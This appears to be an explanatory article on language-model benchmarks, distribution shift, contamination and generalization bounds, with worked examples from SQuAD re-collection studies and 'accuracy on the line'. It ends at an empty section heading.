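# Static and dynamic robustness benchmarks for language models: why fixed test sets miss distribution shift

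## What a benchmark is and what distribution shift means

A benchmark for language models consists of a task, a set of test items with known answers, and a rule for scoring the model's answers. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and researchers use them to decide which methods work. The score measures performance on the test items, but most readers want to know how the model will do on new inputs, which may come from other writers, be in another style or date from a later time. Robustness is the extent to which performance holds up when inputs change in these ways, and a high score on one test does not establish it.

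### How a benchmark works

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, break a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, a dataset split into a training set and an evaluation set, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. Model builders may use the training set however they like, but they may use the evaluation set, also called the held-out test set, only for scoring, because a model trained on it could score well by memorizing the answers. Many datasets also include a development or validation set, which builders use to compare versions of a model before the final test.

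In principle, researchers should use the test set only once, at the end, but the same split stays in use for years. Popular test sets often go through tens of thousands of evaluations, according to the machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

For decades, language researchers split their data at random and required only that the training and test sets contain different items, as Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) recount in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*. The usual assumption is that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every item is drawn separately from the same source. If that holds and the test set is large enough, the test score is a fair estimate of performance on further items from that source, but not necessarily on items from other sources.

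Two tasks appear in most of the classic experiments. One is extractive question answering, in which the model reads a passage and picks out the stretch of text that answers a question. In one item from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), the passage explains that precipitation "falls under gravity", the question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". Crowdworkers wrote 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. The team divided the articles at random, 80% for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing, so a test question always concerns an article outside the training set. However, the training and test articles all come from Wikipedia, and the crowdworkers who wrote the questions all followed the same instructions.

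The other task is natural language inference. The model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) from photo captions. About 2,500 workers wrote one sentence per label for each caption they received. Their instructions used the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" as an example. "There are animals outdoors" follows from it, "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts it, and "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" may or may not be true. The corpus has 550,152 training pairs and 10,000 each for development and testing. On the pairs that the team had checked, all five annotators chose the same label only 58% of the time.

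### From DARPA to general models

This format arose because a funder had difficulty telling whether its money was producing progress. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), senior researchers recall an earlier period of "patient money" from DARPA, the US defence research agency, when grants required no deliverables and laboratories showed their work in toy demonstrations. In the late 1980s, after many unmet promises, DARPA adopted the Common Task Framework: public training data, a narrowly specified problem, and scoring on unseen data. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces the scheme to Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA. In DARPA's first speech benchmark, in 1987, the leading AI systems could not beat plain statistical methods, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Frequent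 scoring also let researchers alter a system, score it again and keep whatever raised the number, a routine that *More than Marketing?* (2024) calls hill climbing. Benchmarks spread through language research around the turn of the century. SQuAD appeared in 2016, followed in 2018 by GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks on which scores rose from between 60 and 70 to above 90 in less than a year. Tests for general models cover many subjects, and the dominant one through 2023 was MMLU, with 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. After leading models passed 90% on it, attention moved to harder sets such as MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, according to *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026).

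### Kinds of distribution shift

Here, a distribution p(x, y) describes how often each combination of input x and answer y occurs. Distribution shift means that this distribution differs between the data used to train or test a model and the data the model receives in use. p(x, y) can be factored as p(x) · p(y | x), the frequency of each input times the probability of each answer given that input, or as p(y) · p(x | y). Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, classifies shifts by which of these factors changes.

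In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the distribution of correct answers for a given input, p(y | x), stays the same. Michel gives the example of a translation system trained mostly on news articles and then used to translate social media comments. The comments are full of slang and typing errors, but what counts as a correct translation has not changed.

Label shift is a change in how often each label is correct. For example, a shop might use a classifier trained on equal numbers of good and bad product reviews, when nine in ten of its own reviews are good. The wording of good and bad reviews is the same as in training, so p(x | y) has not changed, but bad reviews are rarer. A classifier that calls doubtful cases "bad" half the time will therefore be wrong more often. Test set designers build in such differences deliberately. SNLI's workers had to write one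 sentence for each label, so entailment, contradiction and neutral each make up about a third of the corpus, a balance that few natural streams of text would have.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and answer, p(y | x). Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a review of software and praise in a review of mascara. The relation can also change over time, as when a negative word becomes slang for something good (*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, 2025). Hupkes and colleagues call concept shift "label shift", a term that Michel and most textbooks reserve for a change in how often each answer occurs. Hupkes and colleagues also point out that if the input states that the review is about mascara, the same words no longer have two conflicting answers, and what remains is a covariate shift or no shift at all. Prompts to a general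 model often contain that kind of context, but users don't have to supply it.

Michel's remaining category is sub-population shift, in which each group writes as it did before but the groups' shares change. Suppose a model answers 95% of one group's questions correctly and 70% of another's. If nine in ten users come from the first group, its accuracy is 92.5%. If the shares become equal, its accuracy falls to 82.5%, even though the model hasn't changed. For chatbots, the groups might be early and late adopters. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) divides users in WildChat, a collection of about a million real queries, by when they first appeared and how many prompts they sent per day.

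In practice, these kinds of shift seldom occur alone. A new subject area changes the inputs and usually some of the answers. Some assumption about the shift is also unavoidable. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning, gives the extreme case in which every cat is relabeled "dog" and every dog "cat" while the pictures stay the same. No method could learn to handle that change, or even detect it from the pictures alone. Describing a model as "robust" is therefore incomplete without specifying which changes it is robust to.

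### When an input counts as out-of-distribution

The term out-of-distribution was clear enough for a model fine-tuned on one dataset, that is, trained further on examples of a single task. If a model learned inference from SNLI, then SNLI's test set was in-distribution, and sentence pairs from government documents, for example, were out-of-distribution. The training data were public, so anyone could check this.

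General models learn from much of the web and then go through several more rounds of training. *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines "out-of-distribution" separately for each training stage, as an input that is unlikely under that stage's data. A coding request in an odd format may be ordinary for the web text of pretraining but unfamiliar in the instruction-and-response pairs of the next stage. If the model fails on it, the model has the knowledge but fails to follow the instruction. The definition is sensible but hard to apply, because it requires knowing what is likely under each stage's data, and developers often disclose little or nothing about their pretraining text.

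Researchers instead assume a shift. Hupkes and colleagues classified 619 experiments from 449 papers on generalization and found a growing share in which nobody had examined how the test data related to the training data. They suspect that large, often private training corpora are the main cause. When a general model does well on a supposedly unfamiliar domain, it may have generalized, or it may have already seen that domain in training data from the web. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also argues that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, yet fail when the goal or the form of interaction changes.

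Some methods restore a sharp boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs, but they have limitations. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) adds typing errors to inputs from TinyStories, a corpus of machine-written stories that should contain none. The errors are new almost by construction to a model trained from scratch on those stories, but it is a toy model. Seegmiller and Preum started from a fixed set of larger pretrained models, fine-tuned them on one known set of prompts and tested them on another. This makes "out-of-distribution" exact relative to the fine-tuning data, but leaves open what the pretraining had already covered. A third proposal, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, is to fine-tune every model on the same task data before comparing them, so that a weak model loses any advantage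 it had from earlier training on the test task. This evens out preparation between models but does not make the test inputs unfamiliar.

### Three meanings of "dynamic"

A static benchmark's items stay fixed after publication, so a model released today can be compared with one tested three years ago. "Dynamic" benchmarks give up some of this comparability, and the term covers three different procedures.

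- **Adversarial rounds.** People write items that the current model gets wrong, developers train a new model with those items, and the writers start again on the new model. The aim, in the words of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, is a benchmark that "gets harder as models improve".
- **Renewal over time.** The organisers add or replace items at intervals, using recent material. LiveBench, for example, takes in new problems every month from sources such as programming and mathematics competitions.
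- **Generation at test time.** A program produces new items when the test runs. *BeyondBench* (2025) uses "dynamic" in this sense, for systems such as DyVal, which generates mathematics and logic problems.

Writers do not always distinguish these kinds of dynamic benchmark. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines dynamic benchmarking as generating problems on the fly, but its example is LiveCodeBench, which collects newly published contest problems. The difference matters for robustness. Adversarial writing moves the items towards what is hard for one particular model, which may differ from what users ask. Renewal captures change over time, but only in the sources the organisers draw on. A generator can produce a million unseen problems from a single template, but they are an ordinary i.i.d. test for a model trained on that template.

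### Shift, contamination and saturation

Critics of fixed test sets tend to treat several distinct problems as one. Distribution shift means that the test items do not represent the inputs that matter in real use. Contamination means that test items, or close copies, are in a model's training data. Items on the public web are liable to end up there, and *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that keeps its own test set private, notes that one can sometimes detect contamination afterwards but never undo it. Saturation means that the leading models score too close together to tell apart. For example, current methods reach about 99.87% on MNIST, the classic test of recognizing handwritten digits.

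Saturation, contamination and distribution shift can each occur without the others. A test can saturate because its task is easy, even if no items have leaked. A secret exam written last week has no contamination, but it may still poorly represent what nurses or teenagers will type into a chatbot. Harder questions restore the spread between models' scores, and private questions prevent memorization, but neither widens the range of inputs if the new questions come from the same kind of source as the old ones.

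Shift and contamination can look alike in the data, though. When a model does worse on new items than on old ones, it may have memorized the old ones, or the new ones may be a different kind of item. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) reports tests of three contamination detectors on 25 models. One of them, LLM Dataset Inference, compares suspect items with a validation set on the assumption that both come from the same distribution, and it raised false alarms when they did not.

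*NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, shows how a benchmark can avoid this confusion. Its organisers used the same procedure to select 500 items for a test split, which they never publish, and 498 for a validation split, which they release. Both splits cover the same 17 areas of law, so if a new model scores far higher on the released items, the likely explanation is that it trained on them, not that the subject matter differs. The gap has to be wide because, with about 500 items in each split, a difference of a point or two can arise by chance. The check detects only contamination. Both splits come from the same pool of questions, so a model that handles these well but fails on the way ordinary people describe their legal troubles would show no gap.

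## What a held-out score guarantees in theory

A held-out score is an average over a sample of items, so statisticians can calculate how far it is likely to be from the true average for items from the same source. General theorems also cover inputs from other sources, but most give bounds too loose to use or depend on quantities that nobody can measure without collecting new labeled data.

### Hoeffding's inequality

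Count each correct answer as 1 and each wrong answer as 0. The test accuracy is the average of these n numbers. The true accuracy is the average that the model would reach on an endless supply of items from the same source. Hoeffding's inequality, which dates from 1963, limits the probability that the two differ by some margin ε or more:

Pr(|test accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to δ = 0.05 and solve for ε. The result is the margin in what *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) calls the hold-out bound:

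ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With 10,000 items, ε is √(3.69 / 20,000), or about 0.014. A model that answers 90% of them correctly therefore has a true accuracy between 88.6% and 91.4%, with 95% confidence. The great strength of a held-out test is that this formula doesn't depend on the model's size or how it learned, so the test works for models whose behavior nobody can derive from theory.

The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of items. With 500 items it is about 6 points, and halving it takes four times as many items. The margin is also the same for every model, so it is wider than necessary for good ones. Maurer and Pontil (2009) point out in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization* that an interval based on the variance of the scores can be narrower. At 90% accuracy and 10,000 items, its margin would be about 0.8 points instead of 1.4.

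For rare failures, the number of questions needed depends heavily on which bound is used. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) considers how many it takes to confirm that a model gives ridiculous answers less than 0.052% of the time. The Chernoff bound, which takes the low rate into account, requires fewer than 10,000. Hoeffding's inequality would require more than five million, even if none of the answers were ridiculous.

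### What the guarantee assumes

Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the guarantee requires i.i.d. items, a large enough test set, and test data that are independent of the model. The necessary size can be calculated, but the other two conditions are easy to violate without noticing.

Test items are not independent when they come in clusters. SQuAD's test set has 9,533 questions but only 46 articles, according to *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* by Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020). Questions about one article share its subject and vocabulary. If a model got either all or none of each article's questions right, the test would amount to 46 observations, and the margin would be about 20 points instead of 1.4. Real models fall between this extreme and full independence.

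Independence between the test and the model fails when developers learn from the scores. Comparing many models is harmless in itself. If developers finish k models before anyone draws the test items, the margin that covers all of them at once grows only with √(log k / n). For 10,000 models and 10,000 items, it is about 2.5 points. But if developers use each score to decide what to build next, the error can grow as fast as √(k / n), as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* shows with a simple attack on a test of yes-or-no questions:

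1. Produce k "models" that guess at random.
2. Keep those that happen to score above 50% on the test.
3. Answer each question by a majority vote of the ones that remain.

Each surviving guesser has a slight advantage on these questions by luck, and the vote combines those advantages. With 1,000 guessers and 10,000 questions, the vote would score about 57% on the test and 50% on new questions.

Real developers do not work like this, and the textbook gives two reasons why reusing a test set does less harm than in the worst case. Models tend to get the same items wrong, so the number of distinct attempts is smaller than the total. Researchers also mostly care whether a model beats the previous best, so most scores have little influence on later models. A leaderboard can enforce this by announcing a new score only if it beats the record by a set margin.

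The strict version of the rule is to freeze a model before collecting the test items. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) applies it to agents that propose changes to themselves. Its procedure tests each proposed update on a fresh sample and divides the permitted chance of error among all the updates and metrics. Few public benchmarks could collect that much new data.

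### How 90% can become 54%

Even if all three conditions hold, the guarantee covers only one source. Suppose a model answers "when" questions by picking the first date in the passage. The date's position is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in a dataset without being the reason for it. In 95% of the test items the first date is correct, and the model's accuracy on them is 94%. In the other 5% the first date is wrong, and the model's accuracy is 14%. In deployment, the two kinds of passage are equally common.

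| Kind of item | Model's accuracy | Share of test | Share in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First date is correct | 94% | 95% | 50% |
| First date is a distraction | 14% | 5% | 50% |
| **Overall accuracy** | | **90%** | **54%** |

The test score is 0.95 × 94% + 0.05 × 14% = 90%, and the accuracy in deployment is 0.5 × 94% + 0.5 × 14% = 54%. This is a sub-population shift, because the shares have changed while the model and the correct answer to every question have stayed the same. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, since the model does get about 90% on passages from the original source. A test with a million items would give a narrower interval around 90%, and 54% would still be far outside it.

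The shift can also reverse a ranking. A rival model that ignores the shortcut and gets 88% on both kinds of passage would score two points lower on the leaderboard but 34 points higher in deployment. The rival is better whenever passages with distracting dates make up more than 7.5% of the inputs, which is close to their 5% share of the test.

In this example, the test set has about 500 items with a distracting date, enough to show that accuracy on them is near 14%. But this low accuracy isn't visible in the average score, and someone would have to suspect the shortcut before thinking to score those items separately.

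### How much worse a shift can make things

The example suggests a general limit. A model's error rate is a sum over all possible inputs of how common each input is, times the probability that the model gets it wrong. If no input becomes more than w times as common as it was in the source, and the right answers stay the same, no term of the sum can grow more than w-fold. The total error therefore can't either:

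error in deployment ≤ w × error on the source

A model with 10% error has at most 20% error after a shift where w is 2. It reaches that limit if the inputs that double in frequency include all the ones it gets wrong. In the example, the distracting passages became ten times as common, so w is 10 and the bound is 100%, while the actual error was 46%. For a model with 1% error, the same shift would give a bound of 10%, which is still useful.

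Without a limit on w, a test score guarantees nothing about accuracy in deployment. Deployment may consist entirely of inputs that the model gets wrong, so a model that scores 90% on the test could score 0% in use. This is the normal situation for language, at least formally. Most prompts that aren't very short occur only once, so nobody can compare how common they are in two sources. If an input never occurs in the original source, w has no finite value for it.

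Restricting which features may change can give a more informative answer. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) estimates how a model performs on the worst subpopulation of a given size that can be defined by chosen core attributes of the inputs, such as a user's age or region. A subpopulation that makes up a tenth of the source corresponds to w = 10. If the attribute in the example is whether the first date is correct, the worst tenth consists of all the distracting passages, which are 5% of the source, plus an equal number of ordinary ones. Accuracy on that mixture is 54%, the same as in deployment, whereas the general bound could not rule out 0%. The analyst must choose the right attributes beforehand, because the estimate does not cover shifts in anything else.

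### The Ben-David bound

The best-known theory of shift addresses a slightly different case, in which developers have plenty of labeled data from a source domain S and want to know the error in a target domain T, where most of their data is unlabeled. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) covers tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a product review is positive or negative. In its simplest result, the target error is at most the source error plus two penalties, one for the difference between the inputs and one for the difference between the rules that determine the right answers.

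This result measures the difference between inputs by the variation distance, which is twice the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of inputs under S and T. In the worked example, the share of distracting passages rose by 45 points, so the distance is 0.9. Adding the 10% source error gives a bound of 100%. Ben-David and colleagues note two disadvantages of this distance. It depends on every possible set of inputs, including many that have nothing to do with the model's mistakes, and it can't be estimated accurately from finite samples for arbitrary distributions.

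Their main result replaces it with a distance that depends on the models under consideration. Let H be the class of models that a developer chooses from, for example all linear classifiers over a fixed vocabulary. For any two models h and h′ in H, compare how often they disagree on source inputs with how often they disagree on target inputs. The distance is twice the largest gap over all such pairs:

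d(S, T) = 2 · sup |Pr_S[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Pr_T[h(x) ≠ h′(x)]|, over all h, h′ in H

If two models disagree on 5% of source inputs but 45% of target inputs, d is at least 0.8. The bound for any model h in H is then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the model's error rates on source and target, and λ is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in H can achieve. When developers estimate d from samples of unlabeled text, the bound gains a term that shrinks as the samples grow.

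The proof compares h with h*, the model that achieves λ. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). By the definition of d, their disagreement on the target is at most ½ d higher. On the target, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is wrong, so its error is at most that disagreement plus ε_T(h*). The two error rates of h* sum to λ.

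Both penalties are necessary. λ covers cases where source and target give conflicting answers to the same input, such as "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) stresses that making two domains look alike may not help if no single model does well on both.

The bound can rarely be calculated in practice. Estimating λ requires labeled target data, and Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough of it would not need the theory. Computing the distance d requires a search over all pairs of models, which *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) identifies as a practical obstacle. The usual substitute is to train a classifier to distinguish source texts from target texts and convert its error into a distance, with lower error giving a larger distance. But this gives a lower bound on d,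 and the theorem requires an upper bound, which is intractable to compute even for linear classifiers.

Ben-David and colleagues tried the approach on Amazon reviews, with clothing as the target, but had too little data for the full bound to give meaningful numbers. With books or DVDs as the source, the estimated distance term alone was above one half, the error rate of a coin toss. The problem is worse for larger models. A modern network can distinguish an encyclopedia article from a product review almost perfectly. If H is rich enough to contain two models that disagree wherever such a network labels a text a review and agree everywhere else, ½ d is close to 1, even if one of the models in H answers questions about both kinds of text equally well.

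Later bounds have not solved the problem. Breitholtz (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, evaluated existing bounds on image classification and found every one vacuous, meaning that it guaranteed nothing. Much of the looseness came from the finite-sample terms. Where the source and target domains overlapped, the tightest bound that developers could estimate relied on importance weighting, which gives a source item more weight if inputs like it are more common in the target. This is the same idea as the w-fold bound, but with measured weights instead of a single maximum.

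The theory is still useful as a rough guide. In the review experiments, more distant source domains led to higher error on the target, and the bound had a similar shape to the measured error curve. A developer could reasonably use the distance to decide which new domain to test first, but not as a reason to skip testing.

### Comparing an old score with a new one

Since theory can't predict the effect of a shift, researchers measure it by collecting a second test set. A drop in the score then has several possible causes. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) separates them for image classifiers, and Miller and colleagues apply the same decomposition to question answering. Let S be the old test set, drawn from a distribution D, and S′ the new one, drawn from D′. Write L for a model's average error on a test set or on a whole distribution. Then

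L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

- **Adaptivity gap, L_S − L_D.** The old test may be too flattering because developers chose models by their scores on it. Contamination has the same effect, since a model that trained on the test items is not independent of them.
- **Distribution gap, L_D − L_D′.** The new source may be harder or easier for the model than the old one.
- **Sampling gap, L_D′ − L_S′.** The new items may be a lucky or unlucky draw from their source. Because nobody has tuned a model on them, Hoeffding's inequality or a similar result controls this term. In the new Wikipedia test set of Miller and colleagues, which has 7,938 questions, the typical margin was 0.6 points of F1, a score for the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer.

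The equation is true by definition because the intermediate terms cancel, but it does not give the size of each gap. Suppose a model's error rises from 10% on the old test to 16% on the new one. If the sampling margin is one point, at least five points must come from the adaptivity gap, the distribution gap or both, but one model's scores are not enough to tell which. The gaps can also offset each other, so an easier new test could hide that developers had tuned their models on the old one.

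Testing many models helps show whether adaptivity is the main cause of lower scores on a new test. Later models have had more opportunity to benefit from earlier scores, so if it were, their lead over older models should shrink on the new test. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* reports that their lead grew, and therefore attributes the drops mainly to the distribution gap, even though the new images were collected by closely imitating the original procedure. Miller and colleagues also found no sign of an adaptivity gap on SQuAD. The argument is weaker for general language models, because newer ones may also have seen more of the old test items in their training data.

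### What population a benchmark samples

All of these results assume that the test items were drawn from some distribution, but for many benchmarks it is hard to say what that distribution is. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a learning problem, meaning a particular dataset and metric, from the broader task it represents, such as "question answering". Hoeffding's inequality applies only to the learning problem. A larger test set does not show whether progress on the learning problem carries over to the task, which is a question of external validity.

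*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examines how benchmark makers choose their items. The researchers started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and selected 445 that introduced a language model benchmark. Then 29 experts coded each one's definitions, tasks, scoring and claims. The review is about construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure.

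Only 17.1% of the benchmarks randomly sampled at least some of their items from a defined set of possible items, and 7.0% used this method exclusively. Targeted selection, in which the makers deliberately pick items to cover a range of cases, was far more common (55.2%), as was taking every item that met certain rules (46.2%). Many benchmarks combined several methods. The makers used whatever data were readily available for all of the content in 12.3% of the benchmarks and for some of it in a further 27.0%. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers coding the same paper agreed only moderately.

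Hoeffding's inequality applies to random samples. A targeted set may test a skill better than a random one because it can include rare but important cases, but its average score does not estimate accuracy on any natural stream of inputs. Convenience samples can mislead in less obvious ways. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model will handle the same problems with larger numbers.

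Only 16.0% of benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so most omit even the uncertainty that statistics can handle. Fixed tests can still be valid. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, a generally valid measure of performance on such problems. They also say that contamination has probably helped to raise its scores over time, that its makers did not analyze the errors models made, and that the step from mathematics problems to "logical reasoning" needs a clearer explanation.

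The choice of population matters most when different models are good at different items. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, studied this on four benchmarks, with between 8 and 14 models on each. They shuffled each model's results among the items, which preserves the model's average but destroys any pattern. Performance was more strongly correlated across items in the real data than in the shuffled data. Some items formed groups, and models that failed one item in a group tended to fail the others. On ANLI, a set of inference problems that people wrote to fool a model, the items in a group shared a kind of difficulty, such as the need to add up numbers, rather than a subject.

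They then changed the weights of the items, as if each benchmark had sampled a different population. Giving more or less weight to groups of similar items moved some models up to five places in the ranking. With 100,000 sets of random weights, scores on three benchmarks changed by up to 10%, and the top two models on ANLI traded places in about half the cases. On the fourth benchmark, the news summarization test CNN/Daily Mail, scores changed by at most 3% and the order of the models almost never changed.

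Items drawn independently from one source will also show this kind of correlation if some are harder than others, so the correlation does not prove that the items violate the i.i.d. assumption. Putting random weights on individual items has much the same effect as drawing the test set again. ANLI has 1,200 test items, so a score has a standard error of about 1.4 points from chance alone, and the highest and lowest of 100,000 draws lie more than four standard errors from the mean. Much of the 10% is therefore ordinary sampling noise, and the frequent swaps show mainly that the top two models were too close to separate. The shifts from weighting whole groups of items are better evidence that the mixture matters, although some of those weightings kept only one representative of each group, which added noise.

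Ailem and colleagues conclude that no single distribution is correct for every user. Someone who knows what share of their inputs involves arithmetic, for example, can weight a benchmark's items to match. But weighting only changes how much each existing item counts. If no item resembles a product review or a Reddit post, someone has to collect items that do.

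## Test sets collected again from the same and from new sources

Miller and colleagues collected such items for SQuAD by repeating its original procedure four times, changing little except the source of the passages. One new test set uses Wikipedia again, and the others use New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. Models answered the new Wikipedia questions almost as well as the old ones. They did much worse on the Reddit and Amazon questions, although people answered those about as well as the new Wikipedia questions.

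### The SQuAD experiment

For the Wikipedia set, the team drew 48 articles at random from the list of 10,000 that SQuAD's makers used, excluding those in its training and development sets. They took the text as it stood around SQuAD's release in June 2016, so that later changes in language would not affect the comparison. The newspaper articles date from 2015 and the Reddit posts from January 2016, and the reviews are all of home and kitchen products. From each source, the team selected passages similar in length to SQuAD's.

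Crowdworkers then wrote questions with the same interface, instructions and time per task as for the original SQuAD, at the same hourly rate adjusted for inflation. For each paragraph, one worker wrote and answered up to five questions, and at least two others answered each question separately. The procedure differed from the original in two details. It used a different platform because the original one no longer existed, and workers dealt with at most five paragraphs at a time instead of a whole article.

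The team ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard on the new questions. Developers had to upload their models to enter the leaderboard, so the team could run each model with its original weights and settings. For a human baseline, the graduate students and postdocs on the team answered about 1,000 questions from each new set and from SQuAD's development set. Each first practised on 500 training questions and checked their answers against the reference answers.

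F1 scores for some of the models, out of 100, were:

| | SQuAD | New Wikipedia | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 95.1 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 | 81.7 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 92.2 | 85.7 |
| BERT-Large baseline | 92.7 | 90.8 | 80.8 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 | 69.2 |
| AllenNLP BiDAF | 77.2 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

Model scores on the new Wikipedia set differed from the old scores by 1.5 points on average, and 95% of models were within 2.7 points. New scores plotted against old ones form a straight line that doesn't flatten out at the top, which is evidence against an adaptivity gap. Even the development set, whose answers are public, gave nearly the same scores as the hidden test set, except for three models whose developers had trained directly on the development set.

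On the other sources, models lost an average of 3.8 points for the New York Times, 14.0 for Reddit and 17.4 for Amazon, while humans lost 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0. The change of source may explain little of even these small human losses, because humans also lost 2.7 points on the new Wikipedia set. Humans scored only 0.3 points lower on Amazon questions than on new Wikipedia questions, while XLNet scored 10.6 points lower and AllenNLP BiDAF 20.3.

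Miller and colleagues used the same procedure to collect all their test sets. Their results are therefore stronger evidence about the effect of changing the text than a comparison of existing datasets, which usually also differ in how people wrote the questions. For example, human scores on SQuAD and on NewsQA, a set of questions about CNN articles, differ by 10 points, so a model's lower score on NewsQA may have little to do with news writing. The new Wikipedia set measures the effect of repeating the procedure without changing the source. Human scores on the Amazon questions also show that a careful reader can find the answers.

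The source text did influence which questions the workers wrote, however. In samples of 192 questions per set, about 19% of the Amazon questions and 20% of the Reddit ones required world knowledge to match their wording to the passage, compared with 8% in SQuAD. The team tried to predict the new scores by reweighting SQuAD's items to match such differences. Weighting by type of answer explained only a small part of the drop, and weighting by kind of reasoning explained almost none, so the cause remains unclear.

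### Accuracy on the line

The scores fell in a regular way. When the models' scores on each new set are plotted against their SQuAD scores, the points lie close to a straight line. The slope is 0.92 for Wikipedia (R² = 0.99), 1.02 for the New York Times (0.97), 1.19 for Reddit (0.90) and 1.36 for Amazon (0.89), where R² is the share of the variation in new scores that the line accounts for. On average, a model that scored 10 points higher on SQuAD therefore scored about 14 points higher on Amazon, so better models tended to lose less there.

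Individual models can still fall off the line. XLNet lost nearly 10 F1 points on the New York Times test set, far more than the similar XLNet-123, and its share of exactly correct answers fell by 40 points. The team suspected unusual punctuation characters, but replacing them did not help.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern in other tasks, mostly image recognition. They trained more than 3,000 models and tested each on data from its training source and from a shifted one. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the linear fit had an R² of 0.997 on a re-collected version. R² was 0.984 for 162 satellite-image classifiers tested on images from later years and scored on their worst region. Old methods such as nearest neighbors lay on the same line as deep networks. Training a model for longer or on more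 data from the same source moved it along the line.

These fits use a transformed scale because a one-point gain removes a larger share of the errors when accuracy is already high. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, while going from 50% to 51% removes only 2% of them. The probit transform, Φ⁻¹, stretches the high end of the scale by expressing accuracy as a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. On SQuAD, too, the line for Amazon fits better on this scale, with an R² of 0.94.

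Ben-David's bound allows any pattern within its limits, so it does not predict such a line. *Accuracy on the Line* offers a simple model that does. In this model, the inputs of two classes form round Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, with centers μ and −μ and the same standard deviation σ. A linear classifier projects each input onto a unit vector θ and assigns the class by the sign of the result. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

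Now let the source shift. The center μ is multiplied by α and moves a distance β in a random direction Δ, while σ is multiplied by γ. The new accuracy is

Φ((α θ·μ + β θ·Δ) / γσ)

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen without knowledge of it. The term θ·Δ is therefore tiny, on the order of 1/√d, and what remains is

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

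The ratio α/γ doesn't depend on the classifier, so all linear classifiers lie on one line. If the ratio is 0.7, accuracy drops from 90% to about 81.5%, from 95% to about 87.5%, and from 99% to about 94.8%, so the classifiers keep the same order.

The derivation also indicates when the line should fail. An adversary who knows the classifiers can choose a Δ that greatly lowers the accuracy of one but not another. A pretrained model may do better than the line predicts if its pretraining data contain information about the shift. The data distribution must also keep its shape. Ordinary Gaussian noise added to CIFAR-10 images changes that shape, and R² was only 0.44. With noise that had the same covariance as the images, R² was 0.93.

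### Where the relation breaks or reverses

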